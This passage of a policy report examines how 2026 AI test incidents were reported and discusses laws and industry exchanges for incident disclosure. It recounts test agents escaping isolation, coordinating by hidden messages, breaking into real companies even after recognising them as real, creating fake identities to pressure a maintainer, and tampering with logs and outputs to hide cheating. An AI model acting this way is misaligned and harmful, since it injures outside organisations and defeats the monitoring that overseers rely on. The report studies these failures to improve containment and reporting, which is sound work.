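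When FLARE-AI launched on 1 July 2026, the demonstration version delivered reports to only "a few organizations" that had agreed to receive them, according to Zhu and colleagues. Carnegie Mellon University names CERT/CC's VINCE platform as one of the working connections. The technical paper describes a choice of dozens of recipients, but for organizations without a connection, FLARE-AI produced a list of suggested recipients and a file for the researcher to send. The developers do not appear to have announced wider delivery since then or published how many reports FLARE-AI has sent.

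Success would create new problems. Security researchers warned the team that many slightly reworded versions of the same flaw could flood recipients. El Destape's *La herramienta que las tecnológicas no quieren que conozcas* describes specialists' concerns about filtering out irrelevant reports and finding bodies with enough authority to validate the rest. A standard form makes reports easier to compare, but someone still has to repeat the trials, and few organisations besides the developers have the staff and access to do that on a large scale.

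FLARE-AI also does not keep a central store of reports, because one would attract anyone looking for unrepaired flaws. But this makes it harder to check what happens to the reports. If the three developers received the overdose report and only one acted on it, outsiders would have no central record showing that the other two had not.

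## The AI test incidents of 2026 and the laws on reporting them

FLARE-AI lets outsiders report flaws in AI models. In the summer of 2026, AI developers had to decide what to report about their own models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. UK AISI disclosed that models it was testing had tried to deceive real people. No one is known to have been injured.

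In each test, a model received a hacking challenge and some tools, then worked as an agent, taking many steps without human direction. As in other government and company tests, the testers had switched off some safeguards, so an agent that reached the internet was less restrained than the product customers use.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers publish AI models and datasets. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, an autonomous AI system entered part of the company's infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion earlier that week and told law enforcement. It did not know which model was responsible or who was running it.

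The agents belonged to OpenAI and were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. Some looked for the answers elsewhere, which led them to Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) begins its timeline two months earlier, in May, when agents that were supposed to work in isolation started leaving each other messages on an internal OpenAI service and some gained internet access. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that on 26 May agents wrote a file to an account on Hugging Face, the first confirmed write to any outside platform. In late May, an internal team noticed messages between agents and internet access that was not allowed.

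On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out the internal service, and OpenAI opened a security incident the next day. The leaders who handled it did not know about the messages or understand their significance. Staff rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, and the cybersecurity tests resumed. By 8 July the agents were online again, and on 11 July they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such warning signs.

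Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructs what happened next from a talk OpenAI gave in August. When Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, OpenAI asked whether it was one of the victims. On 19 July, after a security alert, OpenAI began shutting down the tests and investigating. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials it had found while investigating. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the intruder had used them, and OpenAI realised that its own agents were the intruder. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

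For four days, Hugging Face had a record of the attack but no suspect, while OpenAI had the agents but did not know what they had done. The companies connected the attack to the agents by accident. CISA 2015 protects companies that exchange technical traces of an attack, but neither company knew it had a reason to compare records with the other.

Smaller victims found out later. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the attack, and a few more accounts in other tests. It was still notifying the services' owners at the time.

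OpenAI also asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. They read about 1,300 transcripts and found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) notes that the two groups took no payment, did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, and did not see OpenAI's report before publication. OpenAI limited their work to 7–13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The account of the missed signs in May and June therefore comes from OpenAI alone. It is probably accurate, since it embarrasses the company, but outsiders can't tell what it leaves out.

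### How one disclosure led to another

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests and began searching their records for similar behaviour. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which its model, Claude, could have reached the internet. By the end of the second day, it had found three incidents, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

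All three involved test environments run by Irregular, a security-testing company. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access. In fact, internet access was open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

- In four runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's web domain. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. The model's written reasoning eventually identified the company as real in every run, but this did not stop the attack.
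- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it found evidence that the company was real.

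Anthropic considers these cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's training. This fairly describes the open connection, but it is less convincing for the four runs that continued after the model had recognised a real company. Anthropic also cautiously suggests that newer models may respond better, because only the newest of the three stopped, but three uncontrolled cases are too few to show a trend.

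The earliest incidents dated from April, and neither of the two victims Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything. Without OpenAI's disclosure, the cases might have stayed hidden. A partial search could also easily have missed them, because they involved only six of 141,006 runs. A reviewer who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding any of them.

OpenAI's disclosure raised the chance that any other developer's hidden failure would come out (p in the earlier inequality, b + pS > L + C), because journalists, customers and legislators now knew what to ask about. Anthropic also encouraged other developers to search their records.

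#### Meta and the other tests at Irregular

Anthropic told Irregular about its findings on 27 July. On 4 August, OpenAI reported a separate incident in an outside test Irregular ran, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*. The next day, Meta disclosed that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another organisation during a test with Irregular. The order of events suggests that one finding led to the next, but the companies may have found their cases independently.

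Meta's disclosure was the least voluntary. Meta confirmed the case after the news site The Information reported it, according to Fortune (2026). On 7 August, US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive to ask when the company had detected the activity, when it had told the victim, and whether it had told any federal agency. She asked for answers by 7 September.

Irregular stressed that the Meta case was not "a sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action" and that it had no open issues, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Even if this is true, the case may still be worrying, because developers use outside testers partly for independence, but when several developers rely on one firm, a mistake in its setup can affect them all. The proposal for SAFE, the reporting exchange for AI companies, followed these incidents.

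### UK AISI's 122 runs

UK AISI's case was different because the institute had deliberately given its agents internet access, to test them under the conditions a human attacker would have. Its staff ran one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models on two simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) reports that agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations across ten of the runs. Seventeen came from Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

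In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It created false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents reused its accounts.

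The institute's security staff noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Within an hour they had ended every run and isolated the machines. The institute found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that the behaviour had sometimes come close to succeeding and that human vigilance had prevented it.

Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, so the ten runs are not independent evidence, and the figures are a poor basis for estimating how often Mythos 5 behaves this way. The institute is also unsure when the agents acted on a belief that the people were real.

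### How long each step took

In the table, an event counts as discovered when the tester understood that its agents had affected someone outside. Anthropic gave only the month of its earliest incident, so the delay for that incident is a range. The publication date for UK AISI comes from RANE's *Cyber AI agents demonstrate unsanctioned deceptive activity* (2026).

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic | UK AISI | Meta |
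|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 11–13 July | From April | 25–28 July | Not public by 7 August |
| Discovery by the tester | 20 July | 23–24 July | 28 July | Not public by 7 August |
| Notice to the affected party | 20 July | 27 July | By 4 August | Not public by 7 August |
| Disclosure by the tester | 21 July | 30 July | 4 August | 5 August |
| Delay from event to discovery | 9 days | 85 to 114 days | 3 days | Unknown |
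| Delay from discovery to notice | Same day | 3 days | At most 7 days | Unknown |
| Delay from discovery to disclosure | 1 day | 6 days | 7 days | Unknown |

In the two cases of company break-ins for which developers published dates, discovery took longer than any later step. OpenAI and Anthropic told the victims within days of understanding what had happened, so a law setting a short deadline from discovery would have changed little for them. OpenAI's notification time would be much longer if counted from the first write to Hugging Face on 26 May, because the company took 55 days from then to understand its agents' role.

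The notice dates also leave out some differences. Hugging Face had found and contained the attack before OpenAI called. Anthropic sent its notices on one day, but three days later it was still trying to reach the third organisation.

### What the reports recommend for test environments

Isolation was the first defence to fail. OpenAI had blocked direct internet access but left its agents connected to shared internal services that could reach the internet. It is now adding two independent layers of network control, so that a fault in one does not give the agents internet access. UK AISI will require staff to justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default. Its general rule is that containment should hold even if a model tries to get out.

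Testers also need to check their lists of targets. Anthropic's instructions didn't specify where Claude could look for the hidden answer, and nobody had checked that the fictional company's name was not already in use. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably not have gone online if the instructions had listed which systems were in scope. In British bank tests, testers already need the bank's authorisation for every system they attack.

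A task with no solution can lead an agent to go beyond its permitted scope. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as any other to appear there. In some of UK AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge look impossible to solve without going beyond its scope. The institute will now check that the intended solution works, but some of its agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed.

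Anthropic could find six runs among 141,006 only because it had complete logs. Agents must also be unable to alter those logs. At OpenAI, agents tried to alter records of their actions to hide cheating. In more than 7% of the transcripts that METR and Redwood studied, an agent had planted false outputs, mostly as obvious tests. OpenAI and the two research groups found no successful change to the original logs.

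**Live monitoring** would have shortened the delays most. UK AISI caught its agents through general security software that was not monitoring the test itself. Anthropic acknowledges that it could have watched its logs in real time. OpenAI is extending a system in which one model checks another's written reasoning for signs of cheating or deception. OpenAI estimates that this system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, but it made the estimate after learning what to look for.

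An alarm is only useful if the person who receives it has the authority to stop the test. At OpenAI, staff who respond to the most severe alerts can now end an experiment, and they are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. This reverses the burden of proof from early July, when the tests resumed even though nobody had worked out why the agents were sending messages.

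Finally, outsiders need **someone to contact**. Hugging Face published an address for security concerns, but a company that finds an unfamiliar AI agent on its servers may not know which developer to contact. OpenAI plans to specify who decides when to notify affected parties. Hugging Face also had trouble investigating the attack with commercial AI models because their safeguards blocked questions containing real attack commands. It instead ran a freely available model on its own machines, and it advises others to have one ready.

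None of these measures shows outsiders why an agent misbehaved. METR wants developers to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The inquiry at OpenAI is a useful precedent, but OpenAI chose which week the investigators could study.

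### State laws on "critical safety incidents"

Three US states have passed laws that require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that all three define "critical safety incident" identically.

Since January 2026, SB 53 has required developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report needs to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The state's public-records law does not apply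 to these reports. Large developers that fail to report face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline for reports, which go to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. Arnold and Llerena criticise some state laws for restricting what agencies may do with companies' assessments of their internal use of AI. They cite Illinois as a state where a useful finding could go unshared. A state agency may lack the expertise to judge a threat to national security, so confidentiality that keeps the finding from federal officials could defeat its purpose.

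#### The Hugging Face case, clause by clause

The shared definition has four categories, and the last has three conditions. The table applies each to the Hugging Face case.

| Part of the definition | What happened | Satisfied? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to model weights, or their theft or modification, that causes death or injury | No injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk: over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | No such harm | No |
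| Loss of control that causes death or injury | No injury | No |
| Deception against the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring | Agents tried to fool graders and alter logs | Probably |
| Outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" | The test measured hacking skill | Yes |
| In a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" | An autonomous attack with limited damage | Disputed |

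In July, when the public knew little about the agents' methods, Arnold and Llerena wrote that the agents might have deceived OpenAI or might simply have used every available means to finish the task. The evidence published in August makes deception more likely. OpenAI found that agents had tried to erase or tamper with their outputs to make cheating look legitimate, and had written about this explicitly in their reasoning.

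The definition requires deception against the developer and does not mention humans. It could therefore cover attempts to fool the graders and logs, which were the developer's own tools for watching its models. A defence lawyer could argue that the agents were only trying to fool software. OpenAI found little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers, and Greenblatt reports that agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". The attempts largely failed, but the law may still apply, because it refers to techniques used to subvert monitoring and does not clearly require success.

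The next condition is easier. ExploitGym was an evaluation, but OpenAI designed it to measure hacking, not to see whether agents would hide evidence or attack a real company.

The final condition is the hardest to satisfy, as Arnold and Llerena argue. An attack that caused limited financial harm falls far short of 50 deaths, and almost any improvement in a model's abilities could be said to increase the risk. But the counterargument is stronger than they allow, because SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by the kinds of conduct that could cause it as well as by the scale of harm. These include a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model's evasion of its developer's control, and the agents did both. OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote of a critical shift in the security landscape, which would be hard to reconcile with a claim that the incident showed no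 material increase in risk.

The evidence now available makes a stronger case for mandatory reporting than there was in July, but a developer could still argue in good faith that it did not have to report. The timing supports Arnold and Llerena's wider criticism. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, so a 15-day deadline would have fallen on 4 August. It published its findings on deception three weeks after that. A company may have to finish its investigation before it knows whether the law required a report, and by then the deadline may have passed.

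The definition fits the other cases even less well. Anthropic's models attacked real companies, but there is no sign that they deceived Anthropic. UK AISI saw the clearest deception of humans, but the target was a software maintainer and the institute is not a frontier developer. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face case publicly despite the legal doubt. That doubt matters more when an incident has no outside victim to announce it first.

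### The EU rules

The EU AI Act applies to a wider set of harms. Developers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk, which in practice means the most capable ones, must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
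- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, sets deadlines for reporting without "undue delay". Companies that sign it promise a first report within two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm. They must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days after that. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused to sign. It still has the duty to report but has not promised to meet these deadlines.

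The Hugging Face attack appears to fit the five-day category well, and OpenAI made its public statement well within five days. But the AI Act excludes research and testing on models before a company puts them on the market, and a model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage. METR and Redwood estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. The strength of the reporting duty could therefore depend on the model that played the smaller part. The Commission's power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models was also not due to begin until 2 August 2026, after the attack.

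EU officials must keep the information they receive confidential, but Article 78(5) lets the Commission and member states exchange it with countries outside the EU under confidentiality agreements. Arnold and Llerena think US officials could use such agreements to learn about incidents that American law doesn't require companies to report.

### The case for narrow triggers

Arnold and Llerena would replace the shared definition with one that covers unexpected events, signs of advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. A definition this broad could lead to too many reports. OpenAI describes cheating on tasks as a problem in all current frontier models. If a developer made a million test runs a month, agents cheated in 0.5% of them, and the developer had to report every case, it would file 5,000 reports a month, and an official could easily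 miss an important one.

Early reports can also do harm. Writing them may take up the time of engineers who are still trying to contain an agent. A report may describe an unpatched flaw in another company's software, as OpenAI's would have done, and a state office that collects such reports becomes a target for attackers. A developer that must report whatever a test reveals also has a reason to test less. Arnold and Llerena acknowledge this last problem and suggest minimum standards for risk assessments, so that a company can't avoid a reporting duty by skipping the test. They also suggest periodic reports that combine and anonymise less urgent events. For urgent events, a company could send a brief notice first and the details later.

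These arguments support a narrow trigger for reporting, but not waiting for an injury. A law could require a report whenever a model under test gains unauthorised access to someone else's computer system. Such access is easier to establish than deception or catastrophic risk, and this rule would have covered the Hugging Face and Meta cases and all three of Anthropic's. The number of reports would have been manageable, since Anthropic's 141,006 runs would have produced three. The rule might miss UK AISI's case, where the worst attempts failed, and would certainly miss the pump agent that gave overdoses on an isolated network.

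### The FRONTIER Act

The federal FRONTIER Act would do part of this, but it is still a bill. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House with four co-sponsors on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Its full name is the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act.

The bill would require any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report critical safety incidents to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Three of the four types of incident it covers must be reported even if nobody is injured: unauthorised access to a model's weights, deception by a model against its developer, and loss of control of a model. The actions of OpenAI's agents would probably have counted as loss of control. The case of Anthropic's agents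 is less clear, because they used a connection that the testers had left open by mistake. A definition of "loss of control" that mentioned test environments would settle the question.

Like the state laws, the bill asks for few details. It also gives the under secretary no power to demand documents or testimony, so officials could be told of an incident like OpenAI's and have no way to learn of the missed signs in May. But the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk.

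The bill would override state laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting, including the three above, so developers would have one set of rules instead of several. But the bill does not tie this override to its own reporting duties. If a court struck down the federal duties but left the override in force, developers might have no duty to report to anyone in the United States.

### Liability to the organisations entered

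The agents broke into organisations that had not agreed to take part in a test. It is unclear what the testers owe these organisations, and none of the reporting laws specifies it. Under California's SB 53, only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, and victims receive none of the money.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation, but OpenAI's staff meant to keep their agents inside the test. Prosecutors would have to show that someone at the company intended the intrusion, or persuade a court to treat an agent's actions as the company's own. Victims who sued under the act would face the same difficulty.

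A victim could sue for negligence without proving intent, by arguing that the tester failed to take reasonable care and caused a loss. US courts often limit such claims when the loss is purely financial, as the cost of investigating a break-in usually is. The tester's own reports could become important evidence. OpenAI's admission that a team saw forbidden internet access in late May would help a plaintiff argue that the company could have foreseen the attack. Anthropic's list of precautions that it and Irregular could have taken would support a similar argument. Other companies may therefore see a legal risk in publishing such candid reports.

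Responsibility is harder to assign when a developer and an outside tester share the work. Anthropic wrote that it was making repairs as though the fault were its own. That is a sensible way to fix a system, but it doesn't settle who would pay, which may depend on the contract between the two companies. The victims could also have legal duties. If an agent copied customers' personal data while trying to pass a test, the company that held the data might still have to notify those customers under data-breach laws.

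## Exchanges run by AI companies: the Frontier Model Forum and SAFE

AI companies have also designed their own exchanges for dangerous findings. Six frontier developers share information privately through the Frontier Model Forum under a 2025 agreement. A larger group of technology companies has drafted rules for a proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which does not yet accept reports.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

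The Forum's members signed the voluntary agreement in March 2025. A pilot covers Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Frontier Model Forum, anything they share must fall into one of three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws:** problems that may compromise a model's safety, security or intended function, such as a jailbreak or poisoned training data.
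- **Threats:** efforts to gain unauthorised access to a frontier model or manipulate it, including who may be responsible and how they attack.
- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

The category for vulnerabilities seems broader than the definitions in CISA 2015, because a weakness can affect a model's safety even when there is no attacker. Suppose the pump company told the developer of its language model that the model silences alarms. If the developer belonged to the Forum, it could warn five of its rivals. Other pump makers would not hear about the fault from the Forum, since only AI developers take part.

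The agreement also limits recipients to nine uses of a finding, all for safety or security, such as detecting threats, evaluating models and improving safeguards. A developer that learned of a jailbreak of a rival's model could test its own model for the same weakness but could not mention the jailbreak in a sales pitch.

#### Antitrust limits

US antitrust law forbids competitors from fixing prices or agreeing to restrict output, and exchanging commercial secrets can help them do either. The Forum built legal and technical arrangements to comply with that law and protect members' intellectual property, but its public brief doesn't describe them. Sharing only narrow categories of information reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because rivals could also infer how advanced an unreleased model is from a warning that it can design a pathogen. CISA 2015's antitrust exemption would probably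 cover many reports of threats, but not that warning, because it doesn't involve an attack on a computer system.

The legal risk grows when companies agree on a joint response to a danger. InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said in September 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been working together on a safety framework for several weeks. Lawyers warned that such coordination could count as an illegal restriction of output. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government to consider an exemption for safety work, but Lehane thought it unnecessary. The lawyers' warning applies most clearly to an agreement to slow development, while telling rivals that a model silences alarms does not restrict anyone's output.

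#### What outsiders can't check

The Forum calls its first-year results promising and says shared information led to concrete improvements at member companies. It doesn't say how many reports there were or give an example of a repair. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, called the details of how the agreement is implemented and used "unclear". It also found no public evidence that xAI, which is not in the pilot, systematically shares information about incidents or model failures with other companies.

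Outsiders therefore can't check whether members report their serious failures or whether one company supplies most of the information. Members can't easily tell what a rival has withheld either.

The incidents of 2026 are one discouraging sign of how well sharing through the Forum works. In late May, OpenAI staff noticed that test agents had internet access they should not have had, the kind of early warning that the Forum argues is suited to voluntary channels. Anthropic, also a member, began searching its own records only after OpenAI's public announcement in July. Either OpenAI sent no warning through the Forum or the warning did not prompt a search. OpenAI may not have understood in May what its staff had seen.

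The Forum plans to admit other frontier developers, explore sharing with governments and publish more of its lessons. A yearly count of reports and repairs in each category would help outsiders judge the exchange without exposing any particular flaw.

### The alliance behind SAFE

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI models, launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026, six days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The alliance develops and shares open tools for AI security. It grew from about two dozen members to more than 120 in eight days, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Amazon and Microsoft belong to both the alliance and the Forum. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had not joined the alliance as of October, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open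 source AI alliance* (2026).

Nvidia's motives are partly political. Mark Weatherford, its head of cybersecurity policy, said the company wanted to "get ahead of the conversation" in Washington about new AI laws, including laws on open models. SAFE could help Nvidia argue that the industry doesn't need stricter rules.

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, published the draft of SAFE on 4 August and invited comments. According to its *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other alliance members wrote the draft.

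### What members would have to report

Companies could choose whether to join SAFE, but members would accept a duty to report. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, the duty would apply when an AI system does any of the following:

- enters or exploits someone else's system without authorisation
- breaches confidential information
- keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission

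Members would also report certain near misses. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs expects these to be the most valuable reports, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. He argues that nobody publishes cases in which an agent tests a boundary but fails to cross it.

Under the draft, "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", so an operator that believed the target was a simulation would still have to report. SAFE would therefore clearly cover incidents like Anthropic's three. The draft is also easier to apply than state laws on critical safety incidents. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. Under SAFE, the unauthorised access alone would make the attack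 reportable, but only if OpenAI were a member.

The original pump fault is harder to classify because the agent did not enter anyone else's system or expose confidential data. It would be reportable only if SAFE's definition of a near miss included physical danger found in a test. *SAFE Explained*, by Brandon James Allen of the security company Mitiga, argues that SAFE should cover more than harm to third parties because most AI activity happens inside a company's own systems. That change would bring SAFE closer to covering fatal anomalies.

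Members would preserve the agent's prompts, tool calls and a trace of its actions, along with the identities, permissions and credentials it used. Reviewers would examine the whole system, including safeguards, monitoring, staff and suppliers. SAFE could then publish tests, detection rules and recommended settings for others to reuse.

### One incident, day by day

Suppose the pump company joins SAFE and tests its agent on what everyone believes is a copy of a hospital's network. But a technician has left open a connection to a real hospital, and the agent reads patients' records there. The company discovers this at 10 a.m. on a Thursday.

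The table combines deadlines from Axios, Cybersecurity Dive and TinyFish's newsletter article *flight recorders without immunity*. It assumes that every deadline runs from the moment of discovery and that the hospital later sues in a US court.

| Day | What the company does | What the hospital's lawyers could obtain |
|---|---|---|
| 0, Thursday | Warns the hospital and preserves the evidence | The warning, which the hospital already has, and the agent's records through discovery |
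| 3, Sunday | Notifies customers of any credible exposure of their data (72 hours) | The notice, from the company or a customer |
| 6, Wednesday | Sends SAFE a confidential first report (four business days) | The company's copy through discovery, and possibly SAFE's copy through a subpoena |
| 30 | Publishes a preliminary factual report, where appropriate | The public report, without a court's help, and drafts through discovery unless legal privilege protects them |
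| 90 | Provides an update on repairs | The update and the engineering records behind it |

A promise of confidentiality doesn't by itself keep a document out of discovery in a lawsuit, although a judge can limit who sees it. The draft does not remove this risk, since regulators and affected parties "retain their legal rights". The company could postpone the public report, because the 30-day deadline is "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", but a delay would not protect the documents the company already had.

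NASA avoids much of this problem by returning the strip with the pilot's name and destroying the original report. SAFE could not easily do the same, because it has to follow up on repairs 90 days later.

SAFE adds less legal risk than the table suggests. A US company that expects a lawsuit must already preserve relevant evidence, so the hospital could demand the agent's records even if SAFE did not exist. US evidence rules also generally stop a plaintiff from using later repairs to prove negligence. The main new risk comes from the candid report that the company writes within a week, before it knows the full cause. An engineer's early guess in that report about who was at fault could hurt the company years later, even if it was wrong.

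### Does the comparison with aviation hold?

The Linux Foundation cites NASA's reporting system as a precedent for SAFE. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations development official, accepts the basic comparison. He once reported himself to NASA after flying through a corner of restricted airspace. Another transmission had drowned out part of a controller's instruction, and he thought he had permission to enter. He trusted NASA because it was a public body with no power to punish him and no commercial interest in the report.

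Accascina finds no equivalent of NASA in SAFE. Participating organisations would run the exchange, while governments and standards bodies could join only as "non-controlling observers". This should reassure companies that a regulator could not take over the exchange, but it would also mean that public officials could not require SAFE to publish a warning.

The Linux Foundation has some of NASA's advantages. It cannot fine a company, and it does not compete with AI developers. However, it relies on corporate members for much of its income and, unlike the FAA, it cannot waive a government penalty.

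A private body can hold sensitive reports successfully if the law supports it. A 2005 US law lets hospitals send reports of medical errors to patient safety organisations, many of them private. The law keeps most of the resulting analysis out of lawsuits but does not protect the original medical records.

Nvidia's version of the aviation analogy is less accurate. NASA's system relies mainly on written reports, and flight recorder data goes to crash investigators and airlines' own monitoring programmes. But Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, described NASA's system to Axios as one where investigators can use recorder data. He compared a flight recorder to the software that runs an agent and monitors everything it does.

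SAFE would also accept confidential reports of completed break-ins, whereas NASA's promise of confidentiality excludes accidents. The comparison with NASA therefore works best for near misses. A break-in that exposes patients' records is more like an aviation accident, which a public agency would investigate.

### Can companies share without immunity?

SAFE offers no formal safe harbour. TinyFish argues that, until someone solves this problem, companies will act in their own interest, which presumably means reporting less. The alliance answers that security companies already have a culture of sharing what they know about attackers. Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* describes this sharing as a "force multiplier" for defenders. Julien Soriano, an Nvidia security executive, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted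 to share.

This is weak evidence that companies will report their own failures. A company that shares an attacker's internet address usually reveals little about its own mistakes, but a SAFE report would describe what the company got wrong. Soriano was also speaking before any company could file a report. And US companies have some protection when they share threat information, because CISA 2015 shields them from lawsuits over the sharing itself.

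That shield could also cover part of a SAFE report, because the pump agent's route into the hospital's network is probably a cyber threat indicator. So TinyFish's claim that SAFE has no legal safe harbour "of any kind" is slightly too strong. But the hospital could still sue over the intrusion and demand the report in discovery.

Ariel Parnes, Mitiga's co-founder, thinks SAFE will work only if its purpose is learning. He says the US securities regulator's rule, which requires listed companies to disclose serious cyber incidents within four business days, instead encourages them to share the minimum. He expects engineers rather than lawyers to shape discussions in SAFE. But SAFE would also have a four-day deadline, followed by a public report, and a prudent company would have a lawyer review both documents.

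### Would immunity be justified?

Justin Philip Flores, a reader who commented on Accascina's article, thought lawmakers would struggle to justify offering AI companies immunity after the summer's incidents. The argument for immunity is that frank reports could prevent harm at other companies. But immunity from private lawsuits would leave victims to bear the losses from a company's mistake and could give companies less reason to be careful. AI executives seldom face physical danger from their product, unlike pilots, who may die in a crash if they make a serious mistake.

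The FAA's waiver doesn't give pilots full immunity either, since passengers can still sue. An equivalent rule for AI companies would waive regulatory fines if a company promptly reported an unintended incident, warned the victims and fixed the cause. It would exclude reckless conduct and repeated violations. Congress could also protect the analysis a company writes for SAFE, as it does for hospitals, while leaving the agent's records and the warnings to victims open to discovery.

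The worked example in the first section suggests how narrower protection could be enough. The legal cost of reporting, L, was 5, and the company stayed silent. Suppose fines account for 1 of the 5, lawyers' use of the candid analysis for 2, and victims' other claims for 2. Removing the fines and protecting the analysis would cut L to 2 and still let victims sue. With a competitive cost of 1, the total cost of reporting would be 3, less than its value of 4, so the company would report.

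The division of L is invented, and a company facing large claims might still stay silent. But lawmakers should try narrow protection before taking away victims' rights, especially since nobody has shown that full immunity would produce better reports.

### Who would control the lessons?

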